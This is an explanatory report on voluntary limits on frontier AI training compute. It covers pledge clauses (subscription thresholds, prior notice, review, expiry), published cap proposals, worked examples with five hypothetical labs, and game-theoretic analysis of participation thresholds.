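# Voluntary limits on AI training compute: entry thresholds, notice, review and expiry

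## Compute-restraint pledges and their five clauses

A compute-restraint pledge is a voluntary promise by AI developers, or by the states that host them, to limit the computing power used to build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The pledge can cap the size of the largest training run, slow the growth of runs from year to year, or limit the share of a company's chips used to develop stronger models. Because signing is voluntary, the terms must attract enough parties to matter and give each of them a reason to stay.

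### Training compute and why people want to limit it

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to turn data into a working model. The unit is the FLOP, which is one such operation. Frontier runs need so many that researchers write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^27 FLOP, which is a one followed by 27 zeros. Chip speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the compute spent on a model to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, chip speed corresponds to the car's speed.

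According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, somewhat under half its rated peak, the site would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 19 days. A smaller site could do the same amount of computation over many months, so a cap on total FLOP restrains different things from a cap on FLOP per second.

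Compute is much easier to limit than data or algorithms, mostly for practical reasons. No developer can train without it, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate the total before a run starts and an outsider can verify it afterwards. Compute is also expensive enough at the frontier that a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Sastry and colleagues (2024) add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is detectable, that suppliers can withhold it, and that the chips come through an extremely concentrated supply chain.

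These pledges depend on the link between training compute and what a model can do. Models trained with more compute, more data and more parameters have tended to perform better, over a period in which the training compute of the leading language models grew about ten-thousandfold. But the link is loose, because capabilities sometimes arrive in jumps and better algorithms let a developer reach the same level with fewer operations. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore use a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that developers can also improve results by using more compute for inference, the running of a finished model, and that rapid growth there could make rules that cover only training ineffective.

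Some people inside the companies would rather limit something other than compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers thresholds on capability, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Detailed plans still include compute limits. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), for instance, prohibits training runs above a compute threshold and restricts research that would make the threshold less effective.

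A lab uses some of its chips to serve customers, some for safety research, and the rest for *capability research*, which Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes as training stronger models and testing better methods. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, define it broadly to include experiments, data generation and filtering, training, the internal use of models to support any of these, and safety work that also raises capabilities. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. The category is large under any definition. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

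### Why a lab that wants restraint may still not stop alone

A lab's leaders may keep going even if they sincerely believe that slowing the whole frontier would make everyone safer. If they stop and their rivals do not, a rival will build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps a little later, and the lab will have lost customers and its influence over what happens next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told CNN in June 2026 that he had a gas pedal and no brake pedal, as Quartz (2026) reported. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement employees signed that July, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

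*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) gives the usual diagnosis in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other side does. That diagnosis may be too pessimistic, and what a pledge must do depends on whether it is. A lab that would keep a pledge as long as its rivals did needs only assurance that they will, which a well-built pledge can supply. A lab that would cheat even if its rivals complied needs to expect that cheating would be discovered and bring a response. Companies probably have both motives, and outsiders cannot easily tell which is stronger.

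A leader may be able to pause briefly on its own without losing its lead, but a lab already in third place has no such margin. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's level (its *catch-up time*), because it initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and that source dries up as the gap closes. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, so they show a mechanism and are not measurements.

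### The clauses

The *subscription threshold* is the number or combined weight of parties that must join before the pledge binds anyone. It prevents a few conscientious signatories from holding back while everyone else pulls ahead. If the threshold is set too high, parties can sign without ever having to hold back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, makes this complaint about Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, which applied only if every rival did the same. The post argues that one rival never will, so Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge.

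A duty of *prior notice* requires a party to tell the other parties, or a third party, before it starts a covered training run or leaves the pledge. This gives rivals time to object, inspect or prepare. If they first hear of a run when the finished model appears, they can do little except hurry their own work.

A threshold can leave every party waiting for the others. *Provisional unilateral action* is meant to end the wait by having one party restrain itself first and invite others to follow. It does so only for a limited time or while stated conditions hold, which keeps the burden manageable. Anthropic came close to this in November 2026, when it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, though according to Diario TI, Amodei presents such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

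The *review body* is the group with the power to find that parties have met a condition, that they have broken it, or that events have made it obsolete. It decides, for example, whether enough labs have actually joined or whether a disputed training run exceeded the limit. Without a review body, each party judges its own case. Limits also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier systems has grown 350-million-fold over 13 years, and a compute limit set early in such a period soon means something quite different.

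An *expiry clause*, also called a sunset clause, ends the pledge on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. This keeps the limit from continuing after the reasons for it are gone. A board may also accept an eighteen-month pledge when it would refuse an open-ended one. The drawback is *compute overhang*, unused capacity that builds up under the limit and that a lab can use all at once when the limit ends.

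Besides these five clauses, a pledge may include a *release clause*, which frees a party before the expiry date if a stated event occurs, such as a rival exceeding the limit. Without one, a party whose rival exceeds the limit must either break its pledge or fall behind. The plan for American regulation in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has a similar provision, which would let the United States relax its limit on risk if China accelerated. A loosely worded release clause is dangerous because any party that wants to leave can claim that the event has happened.

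### Five labs and one pledge

In this example, five labs, A to E, hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of capability research compute. They consider an 18-month pledge that would let the largest training run at most double in size each year, starting from 10^27 FLOP. Without the pledge, the largest run would grow fivefold a year. All these numbers are illustrative.

After *t* years, the ceiling is 10^27 × 2^t and the unrestrained trend is 10^27 × 5^t, so the trend is 2.5^t times the ceiling.

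| Month | Ceiling (10^27 FLOP) | Trend (10^27 FLOP) | Trend ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 4.0 |

At the trend rate of growth, the largest run would reach the month-18 ceiling before the end of month 8, so the pledge delays runs of that size by roughly ten months. If the labs keep buying chips in the meantime, the size of the largest run could jump fourfold on the day the pledge expires.

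The fivefold annual rate follows a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Across that interval, the gap at month 18 ranges from about 2.8 to 5.2. Epoch AI's dashboard of 5 November 2026 still gives fivefold annual growth, a doubling every 5.2 months. There are two reasons to expect slower growth. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach their sensible maximum length, about nine months, around 2027. Epoch AI also argues, in another analysis, that larger projects slow growth because they take longer to plan and build. If growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, the month-18 gap would shrink to 1.4 and the pledge would restrain very little.

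The starting point of 10^27 FLOP is a round number. The largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and at fivefold annual growth the largest run would reach 10^27 only five months later. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, in which the outright caps on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the starting point equals the highest of these caps. The assumption that five labs hold all AI compute is also a simplification. Epoch AI estimates that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top frontier labs, and some of it could go to a sixth lab that never signed the pledge.

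The labs' uneven shares of compute affect how each threshold would work. With a threshold of any three labs, the pledge could take effect with only C, D and E, which together hold 45 percent of compute, while A and B continued without limits. A threshold of at least 75 percent of compute would give A a veto, because the other four labs hold only 70 percent.

### Durable and verifiable

Two tests apply to every design from here on. The first is whether a pledge is *durable*, meaning that each party still prefers to keep it as conditions change. This requires more than a willingness to sign, as the example shows. Assume that each lab's largest run is proportional to its share of compute, with A at 10^27 FLOP on the first day. The ceiling binds A immediately, B after about two months, C after five, D after nine and E after 14, by which time all five labs are training at the same scale. For most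 of its life, the pledge does not constrain E but steadily erodes A's lead. A might still find the pledge worthwhile if it fears an uncontrolled race enough, but its reasons for staying need the closest attention.

A pledge is *verifiable* if the other parties can find a breach in time to answer it. Even conclusive proof is not enough if it arrives after the cheater has secured its advantage. The time available is the *response window*, which Gan derives for the follower as its catch-up time minus the delay in putting a response into effect. He also finds that the window shrinks during a pause, because growing compute lets a secret advance reach the frozen frontier sooner.

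Suppose a lab secretly trains at the trend level in month 12, using the 1.5-million-chip data centre described earlier and the same assumed speed. The run passes the ceiling of 2 × 10^27 FLOP on about day 39 and finishes, at 5 × 10^27, on about day 96. The other labs therefore have about eight weeks to detect the breach before the model is finished. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies could disclose their compute use every two weeks, which would produce about four reports in that period. An annual audit would probably miss it. But frequent reports help only if they are accurate, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that none of the government regimes it surveys can independently verify, by technical means, that reported training compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

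## Published proposals: what to limit and at what level

The five-lab pledge caps the size of the largest training run, the most common limit in published proposals. Other proposals limit different quantities, and the choice matters because labs can get around each limit in a different way.

### Five quantities a pledge can limit

A cap on *total FLOP per run* covers a large run however long it takes. Labs can get around it with better algorithms, better data or by using more compute for inference. They can also dispute the count, because chips perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter and less precise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts operations as 16-bit equivalents or in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher total. Its definition of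 a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and large searches over training settings.

A cap on *post-training FLOP* limits the compute a lab can use to improve a model after its initial training. Without it, a lab barred from starting a new frontier run could keep training the model it already had. Scher and colleagues treat all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. But they set the limit per run, so a lab could try to split the work into many small rounds, and inspectors would have to decide whether these counted as one run.

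A cap on *cluster speed*, in FLOP per second, limits capacity. Inspectors can check it by counting chips, without knowing what the chips are doing. A lab can respond by training for longer or by splitting a run across several small clusters. To prevent splitting, Scher and colleagues count separate groups of chips as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the chips work on a job together. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also considered memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but concluded that these are too complex and variable to trigger a pause, though they could help in a later investigation.

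A cap on *yearly growth*, such as the doubling in the five-lab example, rises with the frontier, so it needs revising less often than a fixed number. Its main weakness is that a lab can raise the baseline by doing a very large training run before the pledge starts.

A cap on the *share of compute for capability research* covers the experiments, data generation and small runs that a cap on run size does not. Labs can get around it by labelling capability work as safety research, or by paying another company to generate training data. A fixed share also allows more compute for capability research as a lab's total compute grows. If a lab's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, 5 percent of the stock after two years would equal 31 percent of the original stock.

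### Caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

Of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, four set numerical limits, and the other four focus on verification without specifying a level. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, set numerical limits, as do the two proposals already mentioned. Most have a cap above which training is illegal and a lower tier in which a lab needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

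| Proposal | Strict cap per run (FLOP) | Strict cap on speed (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; post-training 10^23 | none | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second |

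Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the 10^25 figure only as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny, so it seems more like a monitoring tier than a ban.

The strict caps differ by up to a factor of 1,000. The highest is about twice the compute used to train Grok 4, and the lowest is about 1/500 of Grok 4's compute.

A machine running steadily at the higher speed limit, 10^20 FLOP per second, reaches 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, but at the lower limit, 10^19, it needs more than three years. In *A Narrow Path*, then, the speed limit would usually stop a run well before the cap on its total compute did. The largest known AI data centre is rated at about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per second, which is 15 times the higher limit and 150 times the lower one. If a pledge applied these limits to whole data centres, its members would have to divide or idle existing sites.

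Lower caps are also harder to enforce. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, but detection gets much worse below that size. At the chip speed assumed in the five-lab example, a 10,000-chip site would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only three days to reach 10^24. Inspectors enforcing the lower cap would therefore have to look for much smaller sites.

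### A draft treaty with the lowest cap

The 10^24 cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its researchers wrote a complete treaty text for states. The institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasoning behind the numbers.

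The institute would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs either, so the institute set the strict cap somewhat below the compute used to train existing models that it considers safe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the strict cap would cost around a million dollars. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach that threshold and two years to reach the strict cap.

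People could keep using existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their developers had released many for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that no government can recall those copies, so they add the separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training.

The institute calls its choice a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms available when the treaty starts. The cap would stop companies from training almost any new frontier model. They seem very unlikely to adopt it voluntarily, and Scher and colleagues do not ask them to.

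Under the proposal's notice clause, a state must give a central technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute before any run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, so either country can stop it.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. Each member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body can change a FLOP threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Amendments also need consensus in the council, and other countries can only recommend them. A review conference meets every three years, which Scher and colleagues concede may be too slow for AI.

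The agreement has no expiry date. A state may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but during that year it must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or military strikes if it appeared to be building superintelligence. These exit rules protect the treaty, but they might well lead some states to refuse to join.

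The draft has no article on entry into force, although several deadlines are counted from that date. Scher and colleagues do consider both the United States and China essential. They also outline a gradual route to the treaty, in which the two countries would warn each other of major training runs well before either accepted a cap. This early stage is the part of the plan closest to a voluntary pledge, and it would make prior notice useful before anyone had agreed on the level of a cap.

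### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a fixed cap of *C* FLOP allows a model as capable as one that would have taken *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP at the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses a *g* of about 3 and suspects the true rate is higher. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3 to 60. The middle column below is only an illustration.

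| | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening after 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Loosening after 18 months | 5.2-fold | 32-fold | 465-fold |
| Time until a 10^24 FLOP run matches Grok 4 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |

Negotiators could lower the cap to compensate, but even at the slowest rate, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can finish a run of that size in a week, and inspectors are unlikely to find every group of 16 chips. In the five-lab example, where the ceiling doubles each year, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year at the slowest rate.

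These rates are averages, and progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress. A review body that met once a year could miss such a change for months.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel regularly revise the cap using broad capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel could adjust the limit. Scher and colleagues want to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, and would allow only approved techniques in monitored runs. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Companies would also find such restrictions very hard to promise, since a useful idea can come from a small experiment or from someone outside the pledge.

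*The Closing Window* adds an account of which failures governments could undo. Its author, Peter Barnett, also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the paper extends the institute's case rather than independently supporting it. He thinks governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring and, with difficulty, from the spread of chips to hidden sites. He considers algorithmic progress and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Such a model might need 10,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

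Barnett expects governments would need some limits on research to restrain progress for more than a few months. If he is right, a fixed cap is enough for a three-month pledge, but an 18-month pledge needs a way to lower its cap over time.

### Four options from the AI Futures Project

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy plans, proposed four ways for the American government to slow frontier AI development. Only two of them, a pause and compute floors, would directly govern how labs use their chips. The group wrote the options as regulation, though it thinks companies could adopt some of them by agreement.

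The simplest option is a temporary *pause*, during which labs would do no frontier training and use all their compute to serve outside customers. Labs could still generate data for later training, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

*Compute floors* proposes letting training resume on a small scale. A lab would devote at least, say, 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. This would be a drastic change. At the lab whose accounts Gan cites, serving paying customers made up at most 27 percent of compute spending.

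Since safety and capability research are hard to separate, the AI Futures Project would require labs to publish the code and results of their safety work. A lab that hid capability research there would have to share its discoveries with rivals. But labs would then keep their best production code out of these experiments, which could make the safety research less relevant. The group would start with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent of compute and raise it only if the arrangement worked. In its modelling, the group assumes that safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which doubles the effective capability share. To stop labs from outsourcing the work, the group would also ban them from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

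A *lag on models used for research* would ban labs from using a model to develop new ones until at least nine months after it finished training. This would have little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a much larger effect if AI began to speed research up. The burden on labs would therefore be smallest if fears of runaway progress turned out to be wrong, which might make the lag easier for sceptics to accept. Auditors would have to recognise when a model was doing AI research, and a lab could try to pass the work off as ordinary programming.

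The group would prefer a *risk ceiling* if regulators could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a limit such as 1 percent a month. The figure comes from an example with three companies, in which regulation cuts the total risk of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent. If each company ran a risk of exactly 1 percent a month and the risks were independent, the combined risk would reach 40 percent after about 17 months. If the dangerous period lasted 30 months, the ceiling would have to be about 0.6 percent to keep the same total. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, because slowing down could raise the total by adding more months of risk.

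The same group's international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would have countries coordinate before any of them regulated heavily at home. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Plan A would make all AI research public and modify chips so that they could only run finished models. A long agreement would also build up a large compute overhang, so the group proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, intended to keep the stored-up chips from fuelling a sudden race if the agreement collapsed.

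### Limits that wait for a trigger

Some proposals have no standing limit and take effect only when a warning appears. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early version for companies in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work until safeguards were in place. Labs would face no restrictions while models passed, but the scheme relied on testing models that already existed, which by Barnett's reasoning could be too late for the most dangerous ones.

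The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published a newer if-then proposal. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that policymakers identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff to running and applying existing models, or to making further automation safer. Because the thresholds apply to research activities, they could take effect before a dangerous model existed. The paper leaves the numerical values of the thresholds to later analysis.

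Another proposal is meant for a crisis in which an American president wants a slowdown within weeks. Treaties are too slow for that. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. Under this plan, governments would first reach an interim deal to gain about three months. American labs would sign a voluntary charter and check each other's compliance. The government would monitor the few data centres large enough for the most dangerous runs with methods it already trusts, namely spies, satellites and inspectors. The United States could start before China joined, and both would use the three months to work out a lasting agreement.

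A fixed cap suits a short deal because it loosens by less than a factor of three in three months, even at the fastest rate in the table. It is less clear that improvised monitoring would work. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, an international pause might require each country to shut down most of its GPUs. The interim plan also does not specify which labs must sign, who decides when the deal ends, or what happens to the chips that accumulate during the deal.

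### Objections to compute caps

One objection is that caps are premature. Fist and colleagues point out that slower AI progress could delay new medicines and economic growth, and that the evidence of a speed-up is mixed. Anthropic's measurements suggested that capabilities had begun improving faster with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Even the AI Futures Project's team is divided over slowing down aggressively now. Some members think it would clearly be good and others expect little or no benefit, but all favour trying milder limits.

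Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that chips become harder to track with every year of delay. These are good reasons to have a pledge ready and to start notice and inspections early, but they are much weaker support for setting the cap at 10^24 or at 10^27.

The other objection is that compute is the wrong target because it is only loosely linked to capability. The AI Futures Project makes a related criticism of its own compute floors. A fixed share provides most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak, but that time would be more useful later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help with safety research. A risk ceiling would delay development during that later period, but it depends on subjective estimates that companies would try to influence and that a hostile government could use against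 a company it disliked.

Rivals making a pledge have a strong reason to accept a cruder measure than estimated risk, such as a FLOP count or a share of compute, because they can check it without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. They would probably never agree on whether one of them had run a risk of 0.9 or 1.1 percent.

### Which clauses the proposals include

| Proposal | Subscription threshold | Prior notice | Provisional unilateral action | Review body | Expiry clause |
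|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | No formal rule; needs the US and China | Yes, before runs and before leaving | No; the two countries start together | Yes, a technical body and a council | No, unlimited duration |
| Four options (AI Futures Project) | Not needed; the law binds all US labs | No; auditors work inside the labs | Yes, the US starts without China | Yes, outside auditors and assessors | No date, though the pause is temporary |
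| If-then rule (Fist and colleagues) | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Not among its steps | Only after a failed test | Yes, the lab with the failed model pauses first | In one version, a shared auditor | No date; ends when safeguards are in place |
| Interim deal | Left open | Left open | Yes, the US can start before China | Left open | About three months, with no fixed date |

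None of these proposals has all five clauses. Provisions for a review body and for acting first are fairly common, but estimates differ on how soon rivals would catch up with whoever acts first. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, in line with Gan's illustrative scenario.

The main things missing from these plans are a subscription threshold (the number of companies that must join before the limits take effect) and an expiry date. Most of the plans rely on governments, which can compel companies to take part and can change the law when it stops working. Companies making a voluntary pledge can do neither, so they would have to agree on the threshold and the expiry date in advance.

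## Game theory and experiments on subscription thresholds

A subscription threshold removes the risk of holding back alone, but it can let some labs block the pledge or profit by staying outside.

### How a threshold changes the payoffs

In this example with invented numbers, five equal labs each choose between restraint and racing. When a lab restrains itself, the added safety is worth 1 unit to every lab, including itself, and the lost business costs it 2 units. Each lab therefore gets 5 − 2 = 3 if all five show restraint, and 0 if all five race. Each cell below gives one lab's payoff from signing and then its payoff from staying out, assuming signatories keep their word.

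| Other labs that sign | No threshold (sign / stay out) | Threshold of four labs (sign / stay out) | Threshold of five labs (sign / stay out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 0 |

Without a threshold, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does 1 unit worse by signing, however many others sign, so all five race and get nothing, although they could have had 3 units each.

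With a threshold of five, signing cannot make a lab worse off. If any other lab refuses, the pledge never takes effect and the signatory carries on as before. If the other four sign, it gains 3 by signing too. This is close to an *assurance game*, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the others do. In an ordinary assurance game, though, a player who cooperates alone is worse off, and the threshold removes that risk.

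A threshold of four removes the dilemma only for a lab whose signature is needed to reach it. If exactly three others have signed, a lab wants to sign because its signature brings the pledge into force. But if four others have already signed, it gets 4 by staying out and only 3 by joining.

### Cheats, holdouts and outsiders

The table assumes that signatories comply. If all five labs have signed and one secretly races, it gets 4 instead of 3, the same gain from defecting as without a threshold. The threshold makes it safe to sign, but ensuring that labs comply afterwards requires detection and a credible response.

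When every signature is necessary, there is a risk that a lab will hold out for concessions. The other four labs would each gain 3 units, so together they would in principle give up almost 12 units to get the last one to sign. A real lab might ask for a higher ceiling or an exemption for a run it has already planned. If several labs try to be the last to sign, the pledge can fail even though all of them would benefit from it.

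Under a threshold of four, the lab left outside gets 4 while each signatory gets 2, because the outside lab benefits from the added safety without limiting its own training compute. The example leaves out the customers that lab could take from the signatories, which would make staying out even more attractive.

### Who can block the five-lab pledge

Labs A to E, from the earlier example, hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of capability research compute. Suppose the pledge needs four labs with at least 80 percent between them. Without A, the others hold 70 percent, and without B they hold 75, so either lab can block the pledge alone. Without C, the others hold exactly 80 percent and can go ahead.

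| Threshold | Labs that can block alone | Most compute that can stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Any three labs | None | 55% (A and B) |
| Any four labs | None | 30% (A) |
| 70% of compute | None | 30% (A, or C and E) |
| 75% of compute | A | 25% (B, or D and E) |
| Four labs with 80% | A and B | 20% (C) |
| All five labs | All | 0% |

A lab with *s* percent of compute can block any threshold above 100 − *s* percent. To deny A a veto, negotiators must therefore accept that 30 percent of compute may stay outside the agreement. If A's share rose to 40 percent, they would have to accept 40 percent. Preventing a veto means giving up more coverage in a more concentrated industry.

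Which labs stay outside also matters. A 70 percent threshold would let the pledge take effect with 30 percent outside, whether that is A, the leader, or C and E together. If A stayed outside, its largest run would be four times the ceiling by month 18. If C and E did, C's largest run would reach about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2.6 times the ceiling, assuming run sizes follow compute shares as before. B, C, D and E would probably refuse to bind themselves without A, which gives A a practical veto whatever the text says. A threshold of 75 percent looks like the best choice for this group because it formalizes A's veto without giving B one.

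Counting signatories is simpler, since anyone can check a list of signatures. But it gives E as much weight as A, and a low number lets the pledge start without the labs that matter most. Weighting by compute fixes this but requires measuring each lab's share. Shares change, so negotiators would have to set a measurement date. If A grew from 30 to 35 percent before enough labs had signed, the others could no longer reach a 70 percent threshold without it. Negotiators must also decide whose compute belongs in the total. If the five labs held only 80 percent of the relevant compute, an 80 percent threshold would require all of them to sign.

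Combining the two counts, as the Kyoto Protocol did with countries and emissions, can prevent two very large labs from activating a pledge alone. Here the four-lab requirement adds nothing to the 80 percent threshold, because the three largest labs hold only 75 percent. A pledge could instead name the labs that must join, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does with states, but each named lab could then block it, regardless of size.

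### Why a future outsider might accept a threshold

Labs have to agree on a threshold before any of them can meet it, and a lab that hopes to free-ride might be expected to object. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) study the same problem among countries, modelling a treaty as a three-stage game in which the countries' own choices determine both the minimum and the number of signatories. In equilibrium some countries join and others do not, and the minimum sustains the partial coalition. In an earlier version (2003), they also report that all countries often accept a minimum even when some do not intend to sign.

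In the example with five equal labs, everybody races and gets 0 if there is no threshold. With a threshold of four, a lab that plans to stay out can expect 4, so it gains more from the rule than any other lab. If the labs choose a threshold before they know which of them will be the outsider, a threshold of four gives each lab an average of 2.4, and a threshold of five gives each lab 3. A threshold of five is therefore better if everyone will sign, but four is better if there is more than a one-in-five chance that some lab refuses for reasons of its own. The leading AI labs are so different that the chance of a lone refusal seems well above that.

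The economist Scott Barrett argues more broadly, in Gan's summary, that environmental treaties work when their terms make both joining and complying self-enforcing. A minimum participation requirement helps with joining, but *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that although almost all such treaties have one, little is known about how well it promotes cooperation.

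### Theory of threshold public goods

Economists study a simpler version of the problem, called a *threshold public good*. A group gets something that benefits everyone, such as a dike, only if its members contribute enough in total. Each member wants the dike but would prefer that the others pay for it.

In 1984 Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed the version in which each person contributes everything or nothing. *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) says they focused on an equilibrium in which everyone contributes with the same probability. The same method applies to the five equal labs with a threshold of four. Suppose each lab signs with probability *p*. A lab gains 2 by signing if exactly three of the other four sign, which has probability 4*p*³(1 − *p*), and loses 1 if all four do, which has probability *p*⁴.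 It is indifferent when 8*p*³(1 − *p*) = *p*⁴, so *p* = 8/9. At least four of the five then sign about 90 percent of the time. The pledge fails the other 10 percent of the time because nobody has settled which lab may stay out.

In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman studied the version in which everyone gets their money back if contributions fall short. A conditional pledge works the same way, since a lab gives up nothing until enough others have joined. Universal refusal is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because contributors lose nothing if the threshold isn't met. Bagnoli and Lipman showed that only outcomes that reach the threshold remain if players avoid dominated choices (those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse) and allow for small mistakes by others.

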